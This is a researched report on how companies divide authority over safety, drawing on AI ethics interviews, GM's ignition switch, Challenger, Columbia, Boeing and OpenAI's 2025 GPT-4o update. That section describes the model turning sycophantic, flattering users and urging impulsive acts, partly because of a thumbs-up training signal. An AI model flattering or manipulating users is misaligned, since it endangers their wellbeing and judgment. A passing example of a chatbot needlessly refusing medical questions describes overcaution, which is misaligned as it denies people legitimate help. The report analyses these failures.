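There is a good argument behind it. Someone who answers only for harm gets blamed when a product hurts people but not when a useful product never appears, so they tend to block too much. If the chatbot company delays its launch by six weeks, some people will miss good advice, perhaps including advice to go to hospital, and a product manager is supposed to consider those people too.

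Product managers have their own bias, since their promotions often depend on shipping. They are likely to weigh benefits and harms reasonably well when both fall on the same customers, who will complain or leave if the product is bad. They have less reason to do so when the harm falls on strangers. In the dispute over the generative AI feature, the ethics team was worried about misuse, which often harms people other than the buyers. The case for letting product managers decide is weakest on misuse, but the product team won that part of the dispute.

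### Legal requirements

The most effective way to change a product team's mind was to show that the law required it. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* recommended using the legal department as the arbitrator, because if a single lawyer says that something is a regulatory requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The lawyer has real authority, as defined in the first section, regardless of their place in the organisation chart, because executives who ignore the advice expose the company to lawsuits and bad publicity. The law also turns a speculative harm into a concrete cost. Some companies had set up teams to document their models or to make the delivery of advertisements fairer.

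An outside company's rules can also restrict a launch. One of the Chinese red teamers tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, and the early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store. Apple could keep the app out of its store even if the product director wanted to launch it. The red teamer said the poor results brought a lot of pressure, and that people joked about the product director and the red team always being on opposing sides.

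This power extends only to problems the law covers. One product or project manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road". Legal work can also displace other work. Another interviewee's team worked on explaining the company's systems to users, then switched to compliance. The interviewee thought the switch was right for the company but not for the users.

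Companies may also do as little on safety as they can get away with. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single her company out. She said her company wouldn't be the least compliant in AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second ...". Under that strategy, a safety objection succeeds only if the product would otherwise be the worst in the industry.

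Companies can comply with privacy law on paper without changing much. For *Industry Unbound*, Waldman spent nearly four years interviewing technology workers, surveying privacy professionals and engineers, reviewing internal procedures and observing design work. Companies had hired thousands of privacy staff, many of them sincerely committed to their jobs, but he found that their work rarely had more than a marginal effect on product design.

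Waldman blames the way managers organise the work. They cut privacy budgets, isolate the privacy department, and place privacy advocates under bosses who stifle them. They also give staff narrow tasks, such as writing notices to users, and have them fill in checklists or use reports that an outside vendor has partly completed. Over time, the staff begin to mistake the paperwork for compliance with the law. Engineers who each work on one small problem come to think privacy is somebody else's job.

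Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains how this can weaken the law. He uses the idea of "legal endogeneity", which the legal scholar Lauren Edelman developed in research on workplace discrimination. When a legislature passes a vague law, companies' compliance staff interpret it in a way that reduces the company's risk, and set up policies, training and audits to match. As these become common, judges start to accept them as evidence that a company has obeyed the law, so the regulated companies end up largely writing their own rules. If a law merely required "a safety review before release", the chatbot company could create a two-page form, and a court might later treat the completed form as proof of a review.

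Others have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same field. A critic in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) called it "a false conclusion" that privacy assessments weren't working. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that vague privacy rules gave privacy professionals more power because companies had to rely on their judgement. The two findings may be compatible. A vague law leaves the decision to people inside the company, so it will strengthen a privacy chief whom the chief executive listens to and do little for one whom managers have already sidelined.

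Waldman's findings are also probably too pessimistic as a guide to safety. Several executives told him that privacy conflicted with their business, because they made money from the data. Few companies profit from safety failures, such as a chatbot overlooking a blood clot, so managers have less reason to undermine a review that protects customers from injury, though they may still do so when it could delay the launch.

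### Crises and sponsors

Ethics staff also gained power during a public crisis, or when one seemed likely. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that they could then "be more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". An engineer who worked against misinformation found product teams more willing to cooperate around elections and during public unrest, when executives worried more about what could go wrong. Some of the changes lasted. A tool that this engineer developed for sensitive content in high-risk periods led to a broader project on such content.

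But a crisis usually comes after the harm, too late to help the people already hurt. It also favours quick fixes like the blocklist. And when public attention moves on, the staff lose most of their extra power.

Some practitioners who spoke to Rakova and colleagues in late 2019 tried to use the threat of a crisis before there was one. They asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. This gives executives a reason to act before anyone gets hurt, but it only works for harms that would make a good news story. Three bad medical answers in fifty might not attract coverage unless a reporter found a patient who had followed one of them.

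A senior sponsor can help with less newsworthy problems. Sympathetic executives and managers paid for ethics staff and new datasets, and during arguments over a release they sometimes pushed for a fix against the wishes of the product's leaders. Several of Rakova's interviewees also said that people listened to their concerns because they were senior themselves. A data scientist who lacked that seniority told the researchers, "More senior people are making the decisions."

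Sponsors can leave or change their minds, and they have less money to give when business is bad. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that ethics teams depended on the "whims of people in power", and that their work could disappear overnight. Companies laid off several interviewees, some before the study and some after their interviews. Those who remained had reason to be selective about which issues they pressed, since product teams that had cooperated might stop when money was short.

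### Mandatory reviews

A required review before release depends less on goodwill than a voluntary one. Metcalf and colleagues quote a research leader who said that if employees saw an ethics process as a useless roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". At some of the companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, reviews began as voluntary, and ethics staff went "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Company leaders made the reviews compulsory after the staff had practised on volunteers.

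In the more developed review processes, the product team had to document risks and test results and get approval from named people at several checkpoints. Products that the legal and policy teams had flagged as high-risk got the strictest reviews. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. The ethics staff could then require essential changes before release, while less urgent ones went on a list for later.

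Such a review gives the staff bargaining power, because the product team needs their approval. It also makes teams think about harm earlier, since they know the questions are coming. One interviewee described the review as another step alongside those for privacy, security and accessibility. Presenting it that way made it easier for product teams to accept, but Waldman found the privacy review ineffective.

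A company can therefore have a compulsory review that rarely changes anything. The applied scientist who was told that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with a compulsory review. *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggests counting how often a company approves an update even though a bias metric exceeds its threshold. If 40 updates exceed the threshold in a year and the company ships 38 of them unchanged, either the threshold is too strict or the review is mostly a formality. Somebody should look at the 38 cases to find out which. A count of zero wouldn't show that the review works, because the company might have set a threshold that no update ever exceeds.

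### The wish for a veto

Before the boom in generative AI, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, 11 of whom did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. When asked about an ideal future, most imagined compulsory reviews and reports before the release of new features.

The call for a veto came from a workshop that the researchers later held at a machine learning conference. The participants, whom the researchers describe as highly self-selected, discussed an imaginary AI company in 13 groups of four to six. Several groups said that a company should first ask whether it ought to build a system at all, and that work must stop if the answer is no. They wanted many people to be able to stop it, including individual employees with whistleblower protection, internal committees, investors and board members. They also said that no other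 consideration should override a decision to stop.

The workshop's proposal would give anyone with a veto the final say on stopping a product, though not on releasing it. This goes much further than Bain's and Microsoft's schemes, which both let a more senior person make the final decision.

Giving the veto to many people makes it more likely that somebody will catch a real danger, but also that somebody will block a harmless product. If n people each object with probability q, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them objects is:

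1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each person who can veto a launch would recognise a dangerous product 30% of the time and wrongly object to a harmless one 5% of the time. Ten such people would together stop about 97% of the company's dangerous products, but also about 40% of its harmless ones. In practice, the difference between having one veto holder and ten would be smaller, because colleagues who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes. But a company that lost 40% of its harmless products would soon look for a way around the veto. If nobody may overrule a mistaken objection, the easiest way is to keep potential objectors from finding out about the product.

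Some companies may already have people who can stop a launch. Metcalf and colleagues note that "companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch", so outsiders hear mainly about the objections that failed. People who succeed may also keep quiet about it. According to *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (Harvard Business Review, 2019), "moral victories can look like punishment" inside these companies, while questionable products earn large bonuses. The interviews therefore probably understate how often safety staff win, but it's hard to say by how much because cancelled products leave little evidence for researchers.

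## Do companies treat safety as distinct from quality?

Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial machinery often have separate staff and procedures for safety, while many software and AI developers treat safety as one part of quality. Quality is how well a product does what its users and makers want. It overlaps with safety a good deal, since a chatbot that invents medical facts is both low-quality and dangerous. But a product can please its users while harming them, or harm so few of them that the average user never notices.

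### Can a good product be unsafe?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A reliable product consistently does what its specification requires, but the specification may be dangerous.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor run by a computer. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every valve as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added the catalyst and started to increase the flow of cooling water. It held the valves where they were, with too little water flowing. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though the computer and the valves had worked as designed.

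A product can also be unreliable but safe. If a railway signal's circuit fails every week, the signal is unreliable and causes delays, but as long as it turns red each time, the trains stop. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses half of all medical questions for no good reason is a poor product but may be fairly safe. A chatbot that answers in under a second and never crashes is reliable, but it is unsafe if it recommends a massage for every swollen calf.

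The other position is that safety is one quality attribute among several. ISO/IEC 25010:2023, the international standard for describing software quality, lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The 2023 edition added safety to this list and defines it as avoiding states that endanger life, health, property or the environment. The 2011 edition covered health and safety risks only in a separate model of how well a product serves people when they use it.

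The standard lists reliability and safety separately, so it is compatible with Leveson's main point. The disagreement is about trade-offs. Teams routinely trade one quality attribute for another, such as accepting slower replies to get more accurate ones. Leveson treats safety as a set of constraints that the design has to satisfy, so a team can't make up for a dangerous reply by making it faster. The standard doesn't require companies to trade safety away, but putting it on the same list as compatibility makes that easier.

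### What the label decides

The label a company gives a problem affects which team owns it, which metric counts and who may stop the release. If the tester at the invented chatbot company files the transcripts about the swollen calf under "answer quality", they go to the team that improves answers, which probably ranks problems by how many users are affected. The product manager then decides whether the fix can wait. If she files the transcripts under "safety", they go to the head of safety, who may have a veto.

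General Motors misclassified a fatal defect for about nine years. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the defect for the company's board and described it in his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). In 2002, a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags.

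GM's engineers knew about the stalls by 2004 but classed them as a matter of "customer convenience" because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They hadn't realised that the airbags would not inflate, although GM had designed them to switch off with the ignition.

A fix for the switch therefore had to compete for funding with fixes for every other annoyance. In 2005, engineers considered several fixes and closed the matter, partly because none of them made an "acceptable business case". According to emails that a congressional committee later obtained, a better switch would have cost about 90 cents more per car but saved only 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims. Valukas found that GM's staff had heard two messages from top management, "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". He concluded that cost would not have mattered if the engineers had classed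 the stalls as a safety problem.

The label also kept the problem away from the people who could order a recall. In December 2005, GM sent dealers a bulletin advising them to have customers take heavy items off their key rings. GM left out the word "stall" because it might suggest a safety problem. The following year, the engineer who had approved the switch approved a stronger one but kept the old part number, which misled later investigators. Other GM staff spent years looking into why airbags had failed in fatal Cobalt crashes without connecting the failures to the switch, although a Wisconsin state trooper had done so in a 2007 crash report that GM had in its files. The committee that decided on safety recalls first considered the switch in December 2013, and the recall began in February 2014. GM initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims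 for 124 deaths.

The label was one of several causes. The engineers would presumably have chosen a different one if they had understood how the airbags worked, and Valukas also blamed committees in which nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. His law firm had worked for GM before, and some critics thought he was too easy on senior executives. Still, once the engineers had called the stalls an inconvenience, they had little reason to investigate what else happened when the engine cut out.

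### What practitioners mean by safety

People with training in safety engineering mostly accept Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability. *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2019) surveyed 124 safety practitioners in 2017, many from aerospace and car making. Of those who answered the question, 89% disagreed that a lack of failures reduces the need for safety work. Leveson had complained that many people confuse safety with reliability, and Gleirscher and Nyokabi suspect that training has since corrected this among specialists. They recruited largely through online groups for safety professionals, so the survey is weak evidence about what anyone else in those companies believes.

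Having a separate word for safety did not guarantee that safety took priority. One respondent reported "no ability to have the safety requirement override standard functional requirements". More than a third of respondents said economic factors often strongly influence how people handle hazards, and about half said this happens rarely or occasionally. Respondents described unsupportive attitudes to safety about as often as supportive ones (24 to 20).

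A separate safety role also has drawbacks. Thirteen respondents said that defining their role clearly gave them clear responsibilities, authority and ways to escalate. But two said it could lead engineers to push safety work away entirely, because the company had divided its people into safety and non-safety teams. This is probably the best argument for treating safety as part of quality, since engineers then can't easily say that it's someone else's job.

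Suhanyiova, Irwin and Flin (2020), in *Product Safety Culture*, studied a large British manufacturer that combined the two approaches. They describe product safety as one aspect of product quality, but the company had a product safety manager in every business unit. In interviews and focus groups with more than 50 managers and workers, some people answered questions about product safety by talking about protecting the workforce, and the researchers had to prompt them to think about the product's users. The company had managed workers' safety for longer, and the users were strangers who might not use the product until years later.

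Imagining those strangers seems to have helped. One participant said, "I think of my family using this product". The researchers call this attitude a "product safety ethic", and it sometimes outweighed formal authority. One interviewee said that some team leaders would stop a manufacturing process even after a manager had told them not to. Others worried that stopping a process would make them look like trouble-makers. One site required each employee to file a report every month, and some respondents thought that larger problems got lost among the reports people wrote to meet the quota. A company can therefore give safety its own metric and still measure the wrong thing. The manufacturer helped fund the study, which relied on what people told the researchers.

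Software developers tend to use the word "safety" for faults in the software. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 16 people who build products on existing AI models. When asked an open question about "AI safety", the developers named hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and reliability problems. One developer's list included users tricking the model into breaking its rules, stolen data, racist outputs, and critical bugs in code copied from a chatbot. Older engineering standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health, so under them, much of this list would count as security or quality.

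The interviewers influenced the result to some extent by steering developers back to technical failures when they brought up carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. Only two of the 16 worked on products the researchers classed as safety-critical, so most had little reason to think about injuries. A developer building a shopping assistant may be right to worry mainly about leaked addresses.

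Safety may also not be listed as a separate quality attribute. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 AI practitioners about nine attributes, including correctness, efficiency, fairness and privacy. The researchers included safety in robustness, which covers how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs and attacks, because the interviews revealed no safety issues outside it. All 15 interviewees said the nine attributes covered their main concerns. In a follow-up survey, 43 of 50 people said the same of an earlier version of the list. The other seven suggested changes, which led the researchers to add maintainability.

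But the swollen calf problem doesn't fit robustness very well. The question is neither unfamiliar nor an attack, and the chatbot gives the sort of answer that usually helps. It might count as a correctness problem instead, but Wang and colleagues found that teams whose products have to respond immediately treated speed and cost as fixed and settled for acceptable accuracy. One practitioner said that more than 30% of users abandon a search that takes longer than a second. If safety is part of correctness, these teams may compromise on it too.

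### Looking for failures or for harm

The methods that companies use to find problems also reflect the distinction. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six companies about two methods from older industries. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a reliability method. A team lists what each part of a product should do and how it could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a priority number:

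priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Suppose the chatbot team gives slow replies a 4 for severity, an 8 for likelihood and a 4 for difficulty of detection, which makes their priority 128. A missed blood clot gets 10, 1 and 10, for a priority of 100, so the team fixes the slow replies first. For this reason, experienced users of the method often look at the severity scores separately.

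System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method that starts from the losses a team wants to prevent, such as a user's death. The team maps who or what controls each part of the system, including the people involved, and asks when an action would be dangerous if it came at the wrong time, in the wrong form or not at all. For example, if a user might have a clot, it is dangerous for the chatbot not to tell them to get urgent medical help, even if every component works. A team using FMEA could find the same problem, but only if someone thought to list "good advice for the wrong illness" as a failure.

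The practitioners saw value in both methods, though they had heard only short introductions. Many already knew a method like FMEA, but much of STPA was new to them. A product manager said that sociologists start from harm, whereas engineers "often think of it in the failure perspective". Engineers routinely tested accuracy, but tests for social harm were "bespoke for every project". Another product manager thought that both methods were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

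### Why ethics staff talk about quality

Ethics staff often present harms as quality problems because product teams already have a reason to fix those. Ali and colleagues found that companies rewarded people on metrics tied to frequent new products, while the results of ethics work were hard to prove or quantify. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff lost the contacts they relied on. A new product manager who doesn't know about earlier arguments over fairness will still understand a complaint about bad answers.

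Some of the interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* used this language as a tactic to avoid arguing about values. Others meant it, and thought an ethical product was simply one that worked consistently for everybody. Several product or project managers believed that neglecting ethics held back innovation because companies had no safe way to release new models. At social media companies, staff looked for fixes that would "still keep people on the platform" or even increase their engagement. One manager gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in how much a platform pays its creators, and called it a "big trustbuster for the customer experience".

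Treating safety as part of quality works well for problems such as hallucinations and abusive language, which drive customers away. Safety staff get cooperation without needing a veto, and they can justify their budget by improving the product's metrics. For many harms, this is probably the quickest way to get something fixed.

It works badly for harms to small groups. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users write in a dialect it handles poorly, and an update cuts the share of correct answers they get from 95% to 80%. Everyone else's share rises from 95% to 96%. The overall figure is then:

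0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 80% = 95.84%

A dashboard can show an improvement of almost a full percentage point even though the error rate for a small group has quadrupled. When an engineer in *Minimum Viable Ethics* proposed promoting better local content about civic life, the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't move its main metrics. Of the 15 practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed, 10 rated fairness as slightly important or not important. Another, who worked on financial fraud, gave it the top rating because the company could face legal action if women got lower credit scores than men with similar finances.

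Other harms don't damage the product, and some make it more successful. Executives at one company wanted to reduce all civic and political content to keep users better entertained, and staff had to argue that some of it was valuable to society. An applied scientist said that blocking or changing outputs that mention certain identities lowers the company's risk of an embarrassing headline but also erases people with those identities from the product. A company that looked only at quality metrics would have no reason to reconsider either decision.

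### Why tests miss rare harms

Quality metrics are also poor at detecting rare harms, even when everyone wants to prevent them. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises the share of replies that users approve of from 70% to 73%, but also raises dangerous replies from 1 to 5 per 100,000 conversations. If the company tests it on 10,000 conversations, it will see about 7,300 approved replies, up from about 7,000 with the old version. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 100, so the improvement is clear.

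The test will contain half a dangerous reply on average. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none at all is:

(1 − 5/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.61

A version five times as dangerous as the old one therefore has a 61% chance of getting through the test without producing a dangerous reply. If it does produce one, it will probably produce only one, which someone may dismiss as a fluke. The company would need about 60,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To compare the two versions properly, it might need 300,000 conversations with each, and someone would have to recognise the dangerous replies, about 3 from the old version and 15 from the new one.

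After launch, with ten million conversations a day, the new version would give 500 dangerous replies daily instead of 100. It would also give 300,000 more replies that users approve of, and the product manager would report that figure.

The company could do much better by testing where the danger is. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is about medical symptoms and that all the dangerous replies occur there. Then 5% of those conversations contain a dangerous reply, and testing just 100 of them has a 99% chance of revealing at least one. But somebody has to think of medical symptoms first, and a general quality test won't reveal that they are the place to look. Methods like STPA are designed to identify such dangers.

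### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Test users liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about it. Soon after the rollout finished on 25 April, it became clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

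A quality metric was partly the cause. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

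Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI chose to launch on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' vague concerns. It later called this "the wrong call", but did not name the person who made it.

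OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also changed its launch rules. Until then, its safety checks had focused on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health, and it had measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. Under the new rules, OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch in its safety review, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised new tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase in which some users could give feedback before a launch.

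OpenAI moved problems that most developers would treat as quality issues into the safety review, where they could stop a release. Ethics staff do the opposite when they present harms as quality problems. GM's engineers might have acted sooner under a rule like OpenAI's, since they wouldn't have had to prove that a stall was dangerous before acting on it.

However, the testers had complained about style, so managers didn't simply override a safety warning, and a more careful company might also have launched. Whether the new rule is good depends on how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be harmless. If that happens with half of all updates, managers will soon learn to discount the feeling, whatever the rule requires. OpenAI didn't publish how often it happens, or specify who would decide the next time the testers' judgment conflicts with the metrics.

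## How have spaceflight, aviation and car making divided this authority?

All three industries separated some of their safety reviewers from the managers responsible for the schedule, usually after people had died. But the reviewers often still depended on those managers for money, promotion or information. Like OpenAI's testers, the rocket engineers who objected the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight strongly suspected a danger but had little data to support their concern.

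### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, recommended against launching the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap, so hot gas might escape through a joint at the forecast launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest launch until then had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight more gas had leaked past a seal than on any other.

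Thiokol had something close to a veto. NASA's procedures required each contractor to certify that its hardware was ready, and managers at successive levels of NASA then reviewed the certification. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he wouldn't go against it.

The argument took place on a conference call between Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F (24°C), and asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call for about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald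 Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers for a vote.

When Thiokol rejoined the call and read out its new recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. The top NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

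The engineers had better evidence than they realised. On the call, people compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings, but left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, later counted them all. Of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, four had damaged O-rings. All three of the colder launches did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

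7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 ≈ 0.017

That is less than 2%. An engineer with the right list could have worked this out in an hour, but the engineers had spent the afternoon rushing to prepare charts for the call.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded that managers had followed the rules, although the sociologist Diane Vaughan had begun her study assuming that they broke them to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found a scorched O-ring in 1981, although the design didn't allow for such damage. They investigated, calculated that there was still a margin of safety, and wrote a formal justification for flying. They did the same when later flights came back with worse damage, so the range of damage they considered normal widened with each flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's own engineers had written many of these justifications, which made their sudden objection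 look inconsistent. NASA also expected engineers to support their concerns with numbers, so a strong hunch about cold rubber wasn't enough. In her account, Marshall's managers didn't report the dispute to their superiors because they considered it resolved at their own level.

The Rogers Commission had judged the managers more harshly. It concluded that Thiokol's management changed its mind at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". That customer was NASA, which was then looking for a second supplier of boosters. Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe with loss of life. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was safe to fly, but Boisjoly and Lund testified that on this call they had to prove it wasn't. Vaughan replied that Marshall attacked every contractor's analysis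 this way, including those in favour of flying.

Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years before the accident, when nobody seems to have thought they were gambling, but less so for the thirty-minute discussion off the line. Mason asked the head of engineering to stop thinking like an engineer, and it's hard to see which rule required that. Still, there is no good evidence that the four managers expected the crew to die. They probably thought the risk was a little higher than usual, though the usual risk had been growing for years.

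### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters, but most of the shuttle's safety staff still got their funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The manager who chaired the mission's management team had the request stopped after she couldn't find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers had to show that the wing was damaged before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

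The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had attended meetings but stayed passive. It told NASA to set up an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it should have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". A programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would therefore need approval from a body with no stake in launching on time.

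In NASA's first version, in 2005, the chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to named specialists called technical warrant holders. Leveson and a team at MIT analysed this arrangement the same year and built a computer simulation of it. They found that success in preventing accidents could weaken the authority. Managers would come to think the problem was solved and move money and good engineers elsewhere, and the warrant holders would then lose the expertise that made people listen to them.

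In 2006, NASA moved the authority into the engineering organisations at its field centres, with parallel authorities for safety and for health. Project managers still run their projects, but they can accept a risk to people only if the technical authorities agree and someone consents on behalf of those who will bear the risk. The person who consents has a role similar to that of the users' representative in the US military's standard. If the project manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, if necessary to the NASA administrator. While waiting for a decision, the project manager may continue the work at their own risk.

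The new arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off parts of the fuel tank that NASA hadn't yet redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam mainly endangered the shuttle, since the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two objectors accepted this argument and didn't appeal, but put their objections on record. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin right, since the shuttle fleet's O-rings had also held for 24 flights before Challenger was lost. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew about the objections and publicly took responsibility for overriding them.

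Another dispute ended the other way in August 2024. Boeing believed its Starliner capsule could safely bring two astronauts home from the space station despite faulty thrusters. NASA's organisations, including the technical authorities, unanimously recommended bringing it back empty, and NASA did. The capsule landed without trouble, and the astronauts came home months later in another company's spacecraft. NASA could be this cautious because it had a second way to get them back.

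### Boeing

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its checking. Boeing has more than 1,000 employees in a unit that approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024), by an expert panel that Congress ordered to review the system, describes this arrangement. While doing this work, an employee is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Members of the unit can therefore use the government's authority to refuse to approve an aircraft, but Boeing still employs them and decides their pay rises.

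This system failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software was already proven in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, the FAA had formal authority over the design, but its specialists didn't know how much more powerful Boeing had made the software during development.

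Boeing's unit members were better informed, but they were also exposed to pressure. A US House committee that investigated the crashes published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers at Airplane Plant* (2020) reports the FAA's allegations that managers harassed people to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them. Boeing also allegedly declined to interview a manager in the unit for a promotion after that manager reported undue pressure.

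In 2021, Boeing moved administration of the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions. The following year it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The expert panel then spent a year checking whether these changes had worked. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

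The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Some unit members said that after they raised a concern, their bosses had behaved differently or they had been given other work without asking for it. Some engineers hardly ever saw their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones "despite the 'on paper' change". Supervisors outside the unit who influenced its engineers' pay and careers also helped to audit how well those engineers did their work for the FAA.

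Boeing also had a reporting system called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved those concerns. Managers might sometimes investigate reports from within their own chain of command. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms to the unit were working, Boeing didn't provide any. Executives had only a small financial reason to ask whether the reforms were working, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

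FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. An engineer could therefore resist all pressure inside the company and still be overruled because someone more senior at the regulator gave way.

The panel didn't publish how many unit members had experienced interference, so its findings don't show how common interference is. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. On the other hand, people with a grievance have more reason to bring up retaliation. The panel's evidence about structure, such as who audits whom, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what people remember or how they feel.

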